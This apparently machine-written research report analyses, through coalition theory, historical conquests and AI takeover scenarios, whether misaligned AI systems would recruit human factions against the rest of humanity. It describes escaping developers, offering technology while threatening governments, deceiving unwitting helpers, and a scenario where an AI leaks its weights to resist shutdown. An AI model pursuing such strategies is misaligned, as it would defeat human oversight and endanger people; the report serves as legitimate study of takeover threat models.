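# Human factions as junior partners in AI coalitions against the rest of humanity

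## The question and the terms it needs

Researchers who work on the risks of advanced AI have long asked whether AI systems could take control of the world from people. States, companies and movements compete with one another, and some might see more to gain from helping a set of powerful AI systems than from resisting it. Accounts of an AI takeover often overlook these divisions and put all the AI systems on one side and all of humanity on the other. Would AI systems that sought control take some of these human groups as partners against everyone else? And what would happen to the partners once the AI systems could win without them?

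Suppose several AI systems have escaped the control of the companies that built them and want the world's resources for their own purposes. They design better technology than any human laboratory, but they cannot yet win alone because they own no factories and run on computers that a government could find and destroy. So they approach a country that has fallen behind in AI and offer it technology that would let it catch up with its rivals, in exchange for factories and workers. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has thought at length about how an AI takeover might go, described a similar offer to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*.

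The AI systems might not make the offer, because they might trust only each other or find it easier to trick the country than to reward it. Whether they would honor the offer is even less certain. By the time the coalition had won, robots might run the factories, no court would have authority over the winners, and the country might have nothing left to withhold.

The relevant writing is spread across the mathematics of voting, histories of conquest and scenarios of AI takeover, and most of it addresses slightly different questions. Much of the argument therefore consists of asking whether theories about parliaments or states still hold when some of the members are AIs.

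### Misaligned AI, factions and coalitions

An AI system is *misaligned* when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the extreme form, in which a system has goals that nobody wants. Misalignment can be less extreme. If an AI system escaped from an American company and went to work for a rival state, its developers would consider it misaligned even if the rival state liked everything it did. A misaligned system may therefore share some aims with some people, which makes an alliance possible.

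The same paper warns that an AI need not be conscious to be a threat, contrary to a common belief. Saying that an AI system "wants" control means that it reliably acts in ways that would get it control. The logic of coalitions is the same whether or not the system also has experiences.

A *human faction* is a state, company, movement or other organized group of people that can act apart from the rest of humanity. People under thirty are not a faction, because nobody can make a deal on their behalf. A ministry with its own troops and budget might be one, even though it is formally part of a state.

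A *winning coalition* is a set of parties strong enough together to impose an outcome on everyone else. The term is used in the mathematical study of voting, where *Power index rankings in bicameral legislatures and the US legislative system* (2017) defines winning coalitions as the sets of players that can force a bill through if they all support it. A legislature has a rule that fixes how many votes are enough, but a struggle for control of the world does not. Strength there is some mixture of weapons, industry, computing power and willing people, and the parties can only estimate the total before they test it. RAND's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* applies similar vocabulary to AI. It proposes to track the loss of human decision-making by looking at which coalitions can decide a matter, how small the smallest of them is, and who belongs to it, but its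 subject is a gradual loss of influence rather than an open bid for power.

A member is *pivotal* when its departure would turn a winning coalition into a losing one. Suppose, unrealistically, that strength comes in units, the world holds 100 of them, and any side with more than 50 wins. A group of AI systems with 45 units, a country with 10, and a company with 3 form a winning coalition with 58. The coalition would still win with 55 units if the company left, but it would lose with 48 if the country left, so only the country is pivotal. (Mathematicians usually call such a member "critical". *Weighted simple games and the topology of simplicial complexes* (2022) uses "pivotal" only for the member whose arrival tips the balance when the members join one at a time.) The political scientist William Riker's size principle says that, under certain conditions, coalitions grow only as large as winning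 requires. It would predict that nobody invites the company.

A *junior partner* is a coalition member that knowingly helps, has been promised a share, and cannot by itself decide what the coalition does. A junior partner can still be pivotal. The country in the example can wreck the coalition by leaving, even though it has no say over what the coalition does. Any security it has comes from being needed, so it could lose that security if the coalition stops needing it.

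### Partners, unwitting helpers and human usurpers

People can help a takeover without being partners in it. An *unwitting helper* serves an AI system's plan without knowing it and has no promise of a share. In his conversation with Patel, Shulman said that AI systems with stolen money could hire people over the internet under false pretenses. Patel imagined an AI system posing as the Yakuza, the Japanese crime syndicates, and asking a government for a server farm, saying that Amazon would not rent it one.

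The people who built that server farm might be indispensable, but they would still be in a very different position from the country that knows whom it is dealing with. They may be paid wages, but they have not negotiated over what happens afterwards, and they cannot threaten to leave a coalition they do not know exists. A theory of bargaining is of little help to them, but it has to account for them, because AI systems need no partner for any job they can get done by deception.

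A junior partner knows whom it is helping, though it may not know how things will end. A government that knowingly works with rogue AI systems is a junior partner even if it believes a promise they never meant to keep. If it helps them while thinking it is buying engineering services from a foreign firm, it is an unwitting helper, however well the deal pays.

Threats make it harder to say who counts as a junior partner. A government might cooperate only because the AI systems could otherwise kill most of its citizens. It would know whom it was helping, but if it were offered nothing except being left alone, its cooperation would be closer to surrender than to partnership. Real offers would probably combine threats against a country with rewards for it, as Patel's guest expected.

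A *human usurper* is a person or small group that uses obedient AI to seize power for itself. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), by Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, considers this danger alongside that of misaligned AI. It argues that if an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches people across most intellectual work) could dominate humanity and did as it was told, whoever controlled it could subjugate everyone else. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* treats one version, in which a company chief effectively becomes dictator of the world, as all too plausible. A usurper may have human supporters who face much the same risk as an AI system's junior partners. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, points out that a coup leader with enough loyal AI could later replace even his closest allies.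 But the person making and breaking promises in that case is a human with human motives, so what holds for him may not hold for a misaligned AI.

The usurper and the unwitting helper can be the same person. Forethought considers a coup that relies on AI systems which only pretend to be obedient. Such a coup might succeed for a while, until the AI systems took power themselves. Until then, the leader would believe he was using them. He would also have trouble finding out otherwise, since a person planning a coup can hardly ask the public, or most of his own staff, to help check whether the AI systems are loyal.

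### What a human group could supply

AI systems that lacked the means to win could get three different things from people.

Labor is the most obvious thing a human faction can offer its AI partners. Computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and somebody has to build the plants that supply these and repair what breaks. In the opening case, a human crew provides this labor by assembling the first robots, when no robots yet exist to do the work.

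Legitimacy is the standing that makes other people go along, such as public office, legal title or the consent of a population. A minister who grants an AI system the right to own property gives it something it could not create for itself. In the comments under Daniel Kokotajlo's post *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, the researcher Lukas Finnveden argued that a few individuals would find it difficult to give AI systems legal rights that other people were unlikely to reverse, and that one would want a government's support for that. Finnveden was thinking of people who try to buy AI systems off, but the same limit would apply to people who try to help them win. This suggests that a state is a far more valuable partner than a handful of sympathizers.

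Physical access means access to sites, chips, weapons and territory. If the server farm in the opening case stood in the partner country, behind its air defenses, an attack on the AI systems would also be an attack on a sovereign state, which might make the AIs' enemies hesitate. A private ally could offer weaker protection by owning the building in his own name.

The three may not last equally long as bargaining chips. Workers can stop working at any time, so they keep some leverage until they can be replaced. A country that has handed over a weapon or a chip plant may be unable to take it back. The value of public consent depends on how much the remaining humans can still do if they disapprove.

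### The middle range of power

The question arises only when AI systems are strong enough to lead a coalition but not strong enough to win without one. If the AI systems had 5 of the 100 units of strength instead of 45, they would have only 18 together with the country and the company, which is too few to win. AI systems that weak could still belong to a coalition as tools or advisers, but people would lead it. If the AI systems had 60 units, they would win alone, and neither the country nor the company would be pivotal.

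*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) lays out a similar scale for a different purpose, which is to examine when people could avoid catastrophe at the hands of a misaligned AI far more capable than they are. In the first case, people can credibly punish the AI. In the second, the AI is too powerful to punish but must compete with rivals for what people produce. In the third, it has no rivals. In the last and bleakest, a powerful AI has no long-term stake in humanity's future. The second case comes nearest to the middle range, since the AI has little to fear from people but still wants something from them. The last step on the scale is a change in the AI's motive rather than its strength, which shows that how AI systems would treat people depends on more than who could defeat whom.

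The edges of the range are blurred. AI systems would not need to be stronger than everyone else combined if the rest of humanity failed to unite. Strength is also uncertain in advance, so AI systems that would probably win alone might still give something up for better odds.

The ability to win a war is different from the ability to live without people. AI systems might be able to defeat every army and still depend on human crews to keep the power on. They would then rely heavily on human workers after the war, even though they had needed no human allies to win it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) observes that this dependence may weaken or disappear as AI systems learn to maintain and copy themselves with less help. *AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes giving AI systems rights such as making contracts and owning property, but one of its two authors conceded in an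 online discussion that conditions might change so that no trade between people and AGIs would benefit both sides.

Nobody knows how long the world would spend in the middle range. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* (2026) predicts that no single person, organization or AI system will dominate all the others for at least a handful of years. If so, no single system will reach the upper edge of the range in that time. A group of systems acting together might reach it sooner, and the same post lists domination by a tightly coupled coalition among the failures to fear. If AI systems instead crossed the range in a few weeks, they might not have time to recruit anyone.

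### Four answers and the facts that divide them

One answer to the opening question is that AI systems in the middle range would recruit human factions, because some factions have what the systems lack and would trade it. A second is that the systems would ally only with one another, because they could reach and enforce agreements that no human group could join. A third is that they would recruit human partners and then drop them, because a promise is unreliable once the party that made it can break it without penalty. A fourth is that they would keep their partners, because doing so would require little sacrifice or because betraying them would carry some penalty.

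The disagreement over whom AI systems would choose as allies came up in the discussion under Kokotajlo's post. Finnveden suggested that AI systems from different makers might all turn out misaligned, overthrow humanity together and share the gains. Tom Davidson, another researcher, asked why they would collude with each other rather than with some human group. He was thinking of people who would use such a deal to prevent a takeover, but his question applies equally to a group that wants to join one.

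The answer depends partly on theory and partly on three questions of fact. The first is what happened to local groups that helped outnumbered conquerors win, such as the peoples who fought beside the Spanish against the Aztecs. Their fate is evidence about whether stronger partners keep or drop weaker ones. The second is how long AI systems would need human labor, access and legitimacy. A long dependence would favor recruiting human partners and delay the point at which dropping them became safe, while a very short one would make the alliance hardly worth forming. The third is how AI systems and people now choose partners in experiments. Present systems are not trying to take control of the world, so their behavior is indirect evidence at best, but the experiments can show whether AI systems favor other AI systems and whether people are willing to side with a machine against other people.

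## When a winning coalition needs another member

AI systems in the middle range of power could not win alone, but they would not need everyone's help either. Under Riker's size principle, the best-known account of coalition size in political science, they would want just enough partners to win. Riker set out the principle in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), which applied game theory to legislatures, elections and alliances.

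Riker claimed this only for games that meet certain conditions, which Damiani (2026) sets out in *Looking for "a Genuine Science of Politics"*. The game must be zero-sum, so that one side's gains equal the other side's losses. Players must be able to make side payments, handing over part of their winnings in exchange for support. They must be rational, and for Riker a rational politician wanted above all to win. They also need perfect information about one another's strength and moves. Under these conditions, Riker wrote, "only minimum winning coalitions occur."

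Riker counted promises about future policy, and even threats of reprisal, as side payments. The game theorist Martin Shubik, who reviewed the manuscript for the publisher, objected that a threat is part of a player's strategy, not a side payment. This distinction matters for AI systems that mix rewards with threats. A country that joins them purely out of fear takes no share of the winnings, so its partners keep more than they would with a willing ally.

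### Why a surplus member costs the others

Robert Butterworth, a political scientist who attacked the size principle in 1971, used an example that Damiani works through in *The Development of Positive Political Theory*. Five equally strong players compete, and any three of them can win. If all five join forces, they have nobody to take anything from, so each gets 0. If four join, they take 20 from the fifth and get 5 each. If only three join, they take 15 from each of the two outsiders and get 10 each.

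Suppose that four of five players have formed a coalition. Any three of them could win without the fourth, and expelling him would raise their payoffs from 5 to 10 each, because he would no longer collect a share and they could take from him too. His payoff would fall from 5 to −15, but his loss gives the others no reason to keep him. They would have to stop at three members, because two would lose to the other three players.

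Riker thought the principle also held when the prize stayed the same whatever the coalition's size, since an extra member would still want part of it. But if extra members made the prize bigger up to a point, a coalition might sensibly grow to that point. For example, a country with chip factories might be worth having as a partner to AI systems even if they could defeat it, because a war might destroy the factories.

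A coalition may have to give up something other than money to gain a supporter. In *William Harrison Riker*, Bueno de Mesquita and Shepsle contrast Riker with the economist Anthony Downs, who thought that politicians cared only about holding office and would seek as many votes as they could get. Riker's politicians also cared about what they could do in office, and each promise to a supporter left them less for their own aims. AI systems that wanted the world's resources would resemble Riker's politicians more than Downs's, because they would have agreed not to take the resources of any country they brought in with a promise.

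### Strength and bargaining power

A coalition that needs all its members can still be stronger than necessary. Suppose three parties have 40, 35 and 25 of 100 votes, and a majority wins. Any two parties can win together, but would lose if either left. All three pairs are therefore minimal winning coalitions, but the pair with 35 and 25 votes has the smallest total, 60.

Two sociologists gave reasons to expect this pairing of the two weakest parties. William Gamson proposed in 1961 that partners expect to divide the winnings in proportion to the strength each contributes. The party with 25 votes would then get 42% alongside the party with 35, but only 38% alongside the party with 40. The party with 35 would also prefer the weaker partner, so the strongest party ends up alone. Theodore Caplow had reached a related conclusion in the 1950s based on control. The middle party would rather join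 the weakest, which it can dominate, than the strongest, which would dominate it. The strongest then has to court the weakest too, so the weakest can become the partner both others want.

Fishburn and Brams had found in earlier work that weaker players tended to have less bargaining power when any minimal winning coalition might form, but more when only the lightest ones did. Their fuller analysis, *Minimal winning coalitions in weighted-majority voting games* (1996), supported this result but softened it, because a player's strength turned out to make rather little difference to its power if only the lightest coalitions form. A weak player can therefore still be wanted as a coalition partner, but its weakness doesn't guarantee this.

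Riker saw the American presidential contest of 1825 as a case in which a strong contender was excluded. The House of Representatives decided it, with one vote per state. Andrew Jackson began with 11 states, John Quincy Adams with 7, and William Crawford and Henry Clay with 3 each. Clay was out of the running but could give his support to another candidate. In Damiani's account, the count then shifted to 9 for Adams, 7 for Jackson and 4 each for Crawford and Clay. Adams and Clay together had 13 of the 24 states, the smallest possible majority. Adams became president and made Clay his secretary of state. The numbers fit Riker's interpretation, but Jackson's rivals were also hostile to him and might have excluded him whatever the count.

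In 1954, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published a measure of bargaining power as distinct from strength. If parties join a coalition one at a time, exactly one arrival turns it from a losing coalition into a winning one. A party's *Shapley–Shubik index* is the share of all possible joining orders in which its arrival does this. For the parties with 40, 35 and 25 votes, the index is one third each, because whoever joins second always makes the coalition a winning one.

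A *dummy player* has an index of zero because it is never pivotal in a winning coalition, however much strength it has. The company with 3 units in the earlier example is a dummy player, since its arrival never turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

### Four parties in three stages

The following example, invented for this report, applies these ideas to AI systems. Strength again adds up to 100 units, and any side with more than 50 wins. The parties are two AI systems, A1 and A2; a human faction, F; and the rest of humanity, R, which for simplicity acts as one party. Each cell of the table gives a party's strength, followed by its Shapley–Shubik index.

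| Party | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (AI system) | 26 (1/6) | 31 (1/3) | 52 (1) |
| A2 (AI system) | 22 (1/6) | 25 (1/3) | 25 (0) |
| F (human faction) | 12 (1/6) | 10 (0) | 5 (0) |
| R (rest of humanity) | 40 (1/2) | 34 (1/3) | 18 (0) |

At stage 1 the two AI systems have 48 units between them, so they cannot win without a human partner. R can win with any one of the other three parties. Four winning coalitions would lose if any member left: F+R with 52 units, A1+A2+F with 60, A2+R with 62 and A1+R with 66. If the parties join one at a time, R turns a losing coalition into a winning one in 12 of the 24 possible orders, and each of the other parties does so in 4. F therefore has as much bargaining power as A1, although A1 is more than twice as strong.

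If partners divided the winnings in proportion to strength, F would choose R, because it would get 23% with R and 20% with the AI systems. R would also prefer F to either AI system, because F would claim the smallest share. F and R together make up the winning coalition with the least combined strength, and on Gamson's assumption it should form.

The answer reverses if partners instead split the winnings in proportion to their index. F would then get a quarter with R but a third with the AI systems. Each AI system would also do better in the three-way coalition than with R, which would take three quarters of the winnings with any single partner. Both rules sound reasonable, but they put F on opposite sides. Coalition theory can therefore show that F has bargaining power at stage 1, but not which side F would join.

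At stage 2 the AI systems have grown a little, and A1 and A2 now win together with 56 units against 44 for F and R. F's strength has fallen only from 12 to 10, but F has gone from being as powerful as A1 to being a dummy player. In this example F's index stays at one sixth as long as the AI systems have fewer than 50 units between them, then drops to zero once they have more than 50, with no gradual decline. A faction that watched only its own strength might not realize that it had lost all its leverage.

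R still has some leverage at stage 2, since either AI system could use its help to beat the other. But if the winnings are divided in proportion to strength, A1 would get 55% by allying with A2 and 48% by allying with R, and A2 would also get slightly more with A1 than with R. The two AI systems would therefore choose each other even if neither preferred AI partners.

At stage 3, A1 can win alone, so A2's 25 units give it no more leverage than F's 5. A junior partner can therefore become a dummy player even if it is an AI system. The table does not show how A1 would treat either of them afterwards.

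### Can a surplus member buy its way in?

Butterworth thought that Riker had overlooked what a member would do to avoid expulsion. In the game of five, expelling the fourth member would lower his payoff from 5 to −15 but raise each of the others' payoffs only from 5 to 10. He could offer each of them 6 to let him stay. They would then have 11 apiece and he would have −13, so all four would do better than if he were expelled, and the coalition would keep all its members.

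Riker replied that this would give three players a total of 33, when the rules allow three players to win only 30. According to Damiani, the reply points to an apparent inconsistency. But the reply does not seem decisive, because the extra money comes from the fourth player, and the four payoffs still add up to the 20 that a coalition of four can win.

Richard McKelvey and Richard Smith gave a stronger answer in an unpublished 1975 paper. They required that every subgroup within a coalition receive at least what it could win by itself. Butterworth's arrangement fails this test. The player who pays the bribes and two of the players he is paying receive 9 between them, but those three could win 30 by expelling the remaining member. Instead of paying 18 to stay, the briber could offer two of the others 12 each, help them expel the third and keep 6.

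Their general result still leaves room for surplus members. McKelvey and Smith proved that, in games where every coalition wins or loses, a winning coalition that meets their test either has no surplus member or has members who would do just as well outside it. Kenneth Shepsle had already shown in 1974 that Butterworth and Riker were arguing without saying what would count as a stable outcome. Under the definition Riker had borrowed from the founders of game theory, coalitions of three, four or five players could all support stable divisions in Butterworth's game. A stricter definition, which lets members object to a division and answer one another's objections, left only coalitions of three. Even these looked precarious to Shepsle, who saw forces that push coalitions toward the minimal size "but fail to keep them at that point."

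The fourth player's way out depends on his being as useful as any other player, so a dummy player does not have it. At stage 2 of the example, F could not offer to replace A2 as A1's partner, because A1 and F together would have only 41 units. It could join only by giving the members something in return. Butterworth's account may therefore fit a weak human faction better than it fits five equal players. The size principle would then be wrong about how many members the coalition has, but F would gain little from joining, because its terms would be only slightly better than defeat.

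### Uncertainty and the record of governments

Riker expected coalition-builders to recruit more members than they needed when they lacked good information. He imagined 101 players, of whom 51 make a majority. Two blocs of 48 loyal members each compete for the five independents. Each bloc needs three of them but cannot see the other's offers or be sure that everyone who accepts its own offer will keep to it. Riker argued that the bloc with more money should approach four or five. Damiani notes that Riker never explained why that bloc should not make three better offers instead.

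AI systems would face far more uncertainty, and people might shut them down permanently if they lost. At stage 1, the coalition of F and R is only 2 units above the 50 it must exceed, so a small error in the estimates could turn its victory into a stalemate or a defeat. The coalition of F and the AI systems has a margin of 10. At stage 2, A1 and A2 could still value F's 10 units as insurance, even though F is formally a dummy player. The more confident they became in their estimates, the less they would offer F for that insurance.

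Riker's allowance for uncertainty also makes the principle hard to test, since anyone can explain away an oversized coalition by saying its leaders were unsure. He proposed looking instead at what leaders do when they know they have too many supporters. After the War of 1812, the Federalist Party virtually disappeared, and nearly everyone in American politics claimed to belong to the remaining party. Riker thought Jackson, who became president in 1829, deliberately drove some of these supporters away to get a smaller party he could use. Riker chose such episodes himself, so they are more useful as illustrations of the principle than as tests of it.

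Damgaard (1969), in *The Parliamentary Basis of Danish Governments*, examined Danish governments from 1901 to 1968. Danish parties voted as blocs, so politicians knew one another's strength unusually well. Damgaard counted a party that kept a minority government in office as a member of its coalition. Leaving aside two periods of overwhelming majorities, he found that the winning coalition had exactly the seats it needed after only four of the elections. After the others, it had between one and nine seats to spare.

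The principle did much better when Damgaard looked at whole parties, which a coalition cannot split to get only the votes it needs. Each of those coalitions needed all its parties to win. But a smaller majority was sometimes possible. The Liberals, Conservatives and Socialists could have formed one in 1957, and the Social Democrats and Radicals could have in 1968.

Denmark's overwhelming majorities did not last. The Reform-Liberal Party held about two thirds of the seats after 1901, but within a few years it expelled the members who later became the Radicals and kept only the smallest majority it needed. All-party governments also ruled during and just after the German occupation. The one formed at the liberation in May 1945 barely held together for half a year, and its successor relied on a bare majority.

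Danish elections also show how abruptly a small party can gain or lose leverage. Damgaard calculated which minimal winning coalitions were possible among the parties willing to deal with one another. After the elections of 1950, 1964 and 1966, the Radicals belonged to none of them. In 1957, with 14 seats, they belonged to as many as the Liberals, who had 46. A Danish party that lost its leverage could hope to regain it at the next election, but F might never get another chance if the AI systems kept growing.

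Damgaard did not think he had confirmed Riker's theory. Denmark often had minority governments with no stable majority behind them, which suggested to him that parties wanted other things besides winning. He also had to leave out several small parties that did not want to join a coalition or that the established parties would not accept. The arithmetic worked only among parties prepared to govern together, and it is much less certain that AI systems and human factions would be.

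### Alliances in civil wars

Civil war alliances are a closer comparison for a struggle with AI systems than parliamentary coalitions are, because groups fighting a civil war have no voting rule and no court to enforce their bargains. The political scientist Fotini Christia, in *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars* (2012), argues that these groups, much like Riker's politicians, want an alliance strong enough to win but small enough to leave each member a large share of power afterwards.

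Christia spent two years researching in Afghanistan and Bosnia, interviewing dozens of political leaders and warlords, according to MIT News' *How civil wars evolve*. She then tested her theory on 53 civil wars with several warring parties. On average, alliances changed about once every three years, and 46% of the original parties in each war split internally in some way. Religion, ethnicity and language stayed much the same while alliances shifted, so they could hardly explain the changes. Christia found that the balance of power explained them better. Leaders chose their allies first, then looked for a shared identity to justify the choice.

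Her explanation adds a commitment problem that Riker's game leaves out. A weak group may fear victory as a junior partner almost as much as defeat, because its stronger ally cannot bind itself to keep its promises. Once the war is over, the ally will have the power and the motive to break them, and no outsider will enforce them. The weak group may then change sides to stop its own ally from winning.

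Abdul Malik Pahlawan, an Uzbek leader in Afghanistan's Northern Alliance, did this in 1997. He agreed to share power with the Taliban, who marched into the northern city of Mazar-i-Sharif. Two days later, as MIT News recounts, he concluded that his group would have less power than he had hoped, so he joined two other ethnic groups in the area and helped drive the Taliban out. Malik could switch sides because he still had fighters and other groups to ally with. A human faction in his position would need to leave an AI coalition before stage 2, while it and R were still strong enough together to win.

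F would be the weaker partner on either side at stage 1, so Christia's argument does not settle which side F would choose. R is more than three times as strong as F. A1 alone is only about twice as strong as F, but the two AI systems together are four times as strong. Siding with them would be safer for F if they were rivals that might each need its help later than if they acted together.

In McAllister, Mampilly and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 2* (2013), Costantino Pischedda, one of Christia's reviewers, questioned whether the logic of minimal coalitions carries over from parliaments to wars, because a stronger side needs time to turn its strength into victory. A barely sufficient alliance takes longer to win than a large one, and a split or a loss of foreign support before then can reverse the balance. Members who worry about losing should therefore accept an ally they don't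 strictly need. Christia answered that they must also weigh the danger of winning alongside a partner strong enough to destroy them, and that a longer war may be preferable.

In Bosnia, Muslims and Croats allied against the stronger Serbs in 1992, as the theory predicts, but they fought each other in 1993, although the Serbs had become stronger still. Christia argued that regional balances of power mattered more than the national one by then, but she conceded that determining when that happens requires further research. Pischedda attributed the renewed alliance of 1994 to intense American pressure.

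He also listed rebel groups that fought one another while facing a far more powerful government. Algeria's National Liberation Front wiped out a rival movement in the 1950s while the French army had about 400,000 troops in the country. Christia replied that her theory is probabilistic and predicts fewer changes of alliance where a government is dominant. Even so, these cases give reason to doubt that human factions would stop fighting each other once AI systems became the greater threat.

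Paul Staniland noted in summarizing the book that groups do join the stronger side when its outright victory looks likely. For factions dealing with AI systems, this would be a poor time to join, because an obvious winner would probably no longer need them.

### Where a struggle for control breaks the rules

A contest between AI systems and people would violate most of Riker's conditions. War could destroy much of what the two sides were fighting over, so neither side would gain everything the other lost. A settlement might leave both better off than fighting. Shubik thought much of Riker's analysis would hold outside zero-sum games, and it probably does as long as partners have to divide something scarce. But the analysis gives AI systems less reason to exclude a partner that adds more to the total than it takes.

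Side payments are a more serious problem. Riker's kind of game theory assumes that partners can make binding agreements, and Damiani quotes the political scientist Peter Ordeshook on the complaint that it doesn't explain who enforces them. In a legislature, a supporter can often collect a promised office soon after the vote. F's 20% at stage 1 would come due only after the takeover, when nobody could enforce the deal, so F would have to discount it for the chance of never receiving it.

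Real factions are also less united than those in the example. Zachariah Mampilly, another reviewer in McAllister and colleagues' roundtable, noted that when a Tamil commander in Sri Lanka and rebel leaders in southern Sudan went over to governments they had been fighting, large numbers of their followers deserted. A government that sided with AI systems against other people might lose much of its army in the same way. Whether that would save the rest of humanity depends on how much help the AI systems needed. At stage 1 the AI systems are just over 2 units short, so more than four fifths of F's strength could defect to R and the AI coalition would still win.

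The hardest assumption to defend is that members' strengths can be added together. Soldiers and chip factories are not interchangeable, and a side with plenty of one might still fail because it lacked the other. Suppose that a winning coalition needs more than 50 units and also at least one human member, because only humans can keep the power stations running. At stage 2, A1 and A2 together could then no longer win without a human member. F's index would rise from zero to one twelfth, although its strength had not changed.

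The added requirement makes more difference at stage 3. A1 would still need either F or R, but it would have no use for A2, which cannot run the power stations. F, with 5 units of strength, would have an index of one sixth, while A2, with 25, would have an index of zero. Although F is the weakest party, it would have leverage that A2 lacked until A1 found another way to run the power stations or R offered to run them in return for less.

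## The case that AI systems would recruit human factions

An AI system with human allies would not have to match the strength of the rest of the world by itself. A single system in one laboratory, with almost no money or weapons, would need godlike technology to do that alone. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argued that conquerors have succeeded with much less. In the early sixteenth century, expeditions of between 168 and about a thousand Europeans overcame empires in Mexico and Peru and seized trading ports around the Indian Ocean, with local groups fighting on their side.

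### Conquest as a way of gathering allies

On Kokotajlo's reading, the Europeans had only somewhat better technology and were only somewhat better at diplomacy and strategy. They also knew little about the places they invaded and kept fighting one another. He inferred that a small AI could take over the world in mildly favorable circumstances, perhaps without any new physical technology. An advantage in shrewdness as large as the conquerors had over their opponents might be enough, and the AI would not need to be able to persuade anyone of anything.

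Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from the same year, described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you." The would-be ruler becomes the obvious side to join, defeats one rival at a time, and uses the allies gained from each victory in the next battle. Suppose AI systems have 20 of the world's 100 units of strength. They would lose to the other 80 together, but if they won over a country with 15 and then another with 20, their coalition would have 55. AI systems that look too weak to lead a coalition might therefore become strong enough by gaining allies, as long as nobody unites against them first. A participant in the discussion of the talk compared conquest to an epidemic. Once an advantage passes some threshold, how far the conquest spreads may depend more on how much there is to conquer than on the size of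 the advantage.

Kokotajlo imagined a war between humans who have AI advisers and humans who don't. The side with advisers wins, but by the end the advisers are the real rulers, using the people who obey them to put down those who don't. The winning faction may never have agreed to be a junior partner. It took on the AI systems as helpers, so it had no reason to bargain over what would happen once they were in charge. Kokotajlo doesn't explain how the advisers come to rule, although the story depends on it. Perhaps a faction that is winning by following its advisers would risk defeat if it stopped during the war. If it could dismiss them afterwards, the result would be an ordinary human conquest.

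Kokotajlo is not a historian and called his cases suggestive, though he later read several histories and kept his view. If he is right about the conquests, a small force can win through allies, but AI systems might not choose that route. Kokotajlo also asked why no local ruler had exploited the Europeans' quarrels and come out on top. He thought European cunning was part of the answer but left most of it unexplained. He expected AI systems to coordinate well enough to conquer the world even while competing fiercely. If they didn't, a human faction might play them off against one another and become the senior partner.

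### The offer to a country that has fallen behind

In 2023, Shulman described to Patel a trade in which AI systems would provide technology in exchange for workers and industry, giving both sides a reason to ally. The AI systems could copy themselves out of the countries leading in AI to offer this trade elsewhere. Shulman thought their knowledge might be worth as much as the planet. He suggested that if the United States and its allies were in the lead, North Korea, China and Russia might accept the offer.

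He also gave a reason to expect that some governments would make deals with the AI systems in the same conditions that would make a takeover possible. If the great powers distrusted one another so much that they neglected basic precautions with AI, those that were behind might also be willing to give up a lot for the latest systems. Governments that trusted one another enough to refuse such deals might never have let the AI systems escape.

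Shulman admitted that such a deal would raise problems of trust. His partial answer was that the AI systems could immediately provide some things whose benefits the country could check for itself. This might get a partnership started, but it would not secure the country's share of the final gains.

Threats would make a doubtful promise more attractive. Governments deal differently with a state that could destroy them than with a criminal, and AI systems able to do enormous harm would be more like the state. The AI systems could also visibly spare those who cooperated while others suffered. Patel asked whether a government might prefer losing most of its population to losing all power to the AI. Shulman answered that its leaders would be choosing between certain death now and a promise that might be true.

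If enough governments chose the promise, human factions would do much of the work of subjugating humanity. None of them would need to want that outcome. Each could be seeking the best terms for itself, as Shulman thought the peoples who joined the Spanish against the Aztecs had been.

### The fear that a rival will accept first

Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to help AI systems build robot armies, and he hoped that even China and Russia would refuse. Shulman agreed that one might hope so but thought the AI systems would have plenty of arguments. They could say that they had never chosen the governments that controlled them, that they had no objection to keeping humanity alive, and that treating their partners well would take few of their resources. They would negotiate better than the best human politicians, and they would know secrets about the leaders they dealt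 with and could threaten them personally. If one country refused, another might accept.

A simple game, using numbers that Shulman did not supply, shows why this last point is powerful. Suppose two lagging countries receive the same offer. Each values the outcome at 5 if both refuse, 4 if it alone accepts, 2 if both accept, and 0 if it alone refuses. Both do best if both refuse, but a country that gives the other an even chance of accepting can expect 2.5 from refusing and 3 from accepting, so it accepts. It should refuse only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will refuse.

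The calculation assumes that the AI systems keep their word. If a broken promise were worth nothing, a country facing those even odds would accept only if it were at least 83% confident of getting what it had been promised. If the AI systems also threatened to punish refusal, so that both countries refusing was worth only 3 to each, the country would accept at any confidence above 50%.

The fear would grow with the number of countries. If ten others were each 95% likely to refuse, independently of one another, there would be only a 60% chance that all ten refused. A country might think every other government sensible and still fear that one of them would give in.

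Patel's hope therefore has to hold for every government whose help could decide the outcome, because Shulman's argument needs only one exception. The number of such governments depends on how much help the AI systems need. In the earlier four-party example, they begin just over 2 units short of winning, so a small country might be enough. If they were 20 units short, they would need a great power or several lesser ones.

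Superhuman persuasion is weaker evidence for partnership, because AI systems that persuasive might get the help they needed without giving anything real in return. Patel himself gave the example of Lyndon Johnson, whom conservative Southerners promoted for decades because they believed he was on their side. As president, he did the opposite of what they expected. AI systems might similarly find willing partners who knew they were helping AI systems but were wrong about those systems' goals, and so never understood the bargain they had made.

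### A recruitment campaign in a recent scenario

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a hypothetical offer of this kind and the response to it. The American government orders the shutdown of Agent-4, a misaligned AI system that has already secretly allied with China's leading AI. Agent-4 leaks its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that any government with enough computers can run it. Then it contacts the leaders of several dozen countries.

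Agent-4 tells them that it was shut down for refusing to serve American dominance. It says that they don't need to trust it completely, that they should trust the United States even less, and that they can switch it off whenever they like. It adds that countries that decline will soon fall behind those that accept.

The United States threatens sanctions against any government that runs Agent-4. It also makes a counter-offer, under which countries that open their large data centers to inspection will share 15% of America's AI computing power and get access to a more trustworthy system. The closest allies also get votes on some major decisions. All of those allies accept, as do some other countries. More than a dozen governments, including those of Russia, India and Brazil, refuse the inspections and start using Agent-4, at first only for unimportant tasks. Many put it in charge of weapons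 as the threat of war grows.

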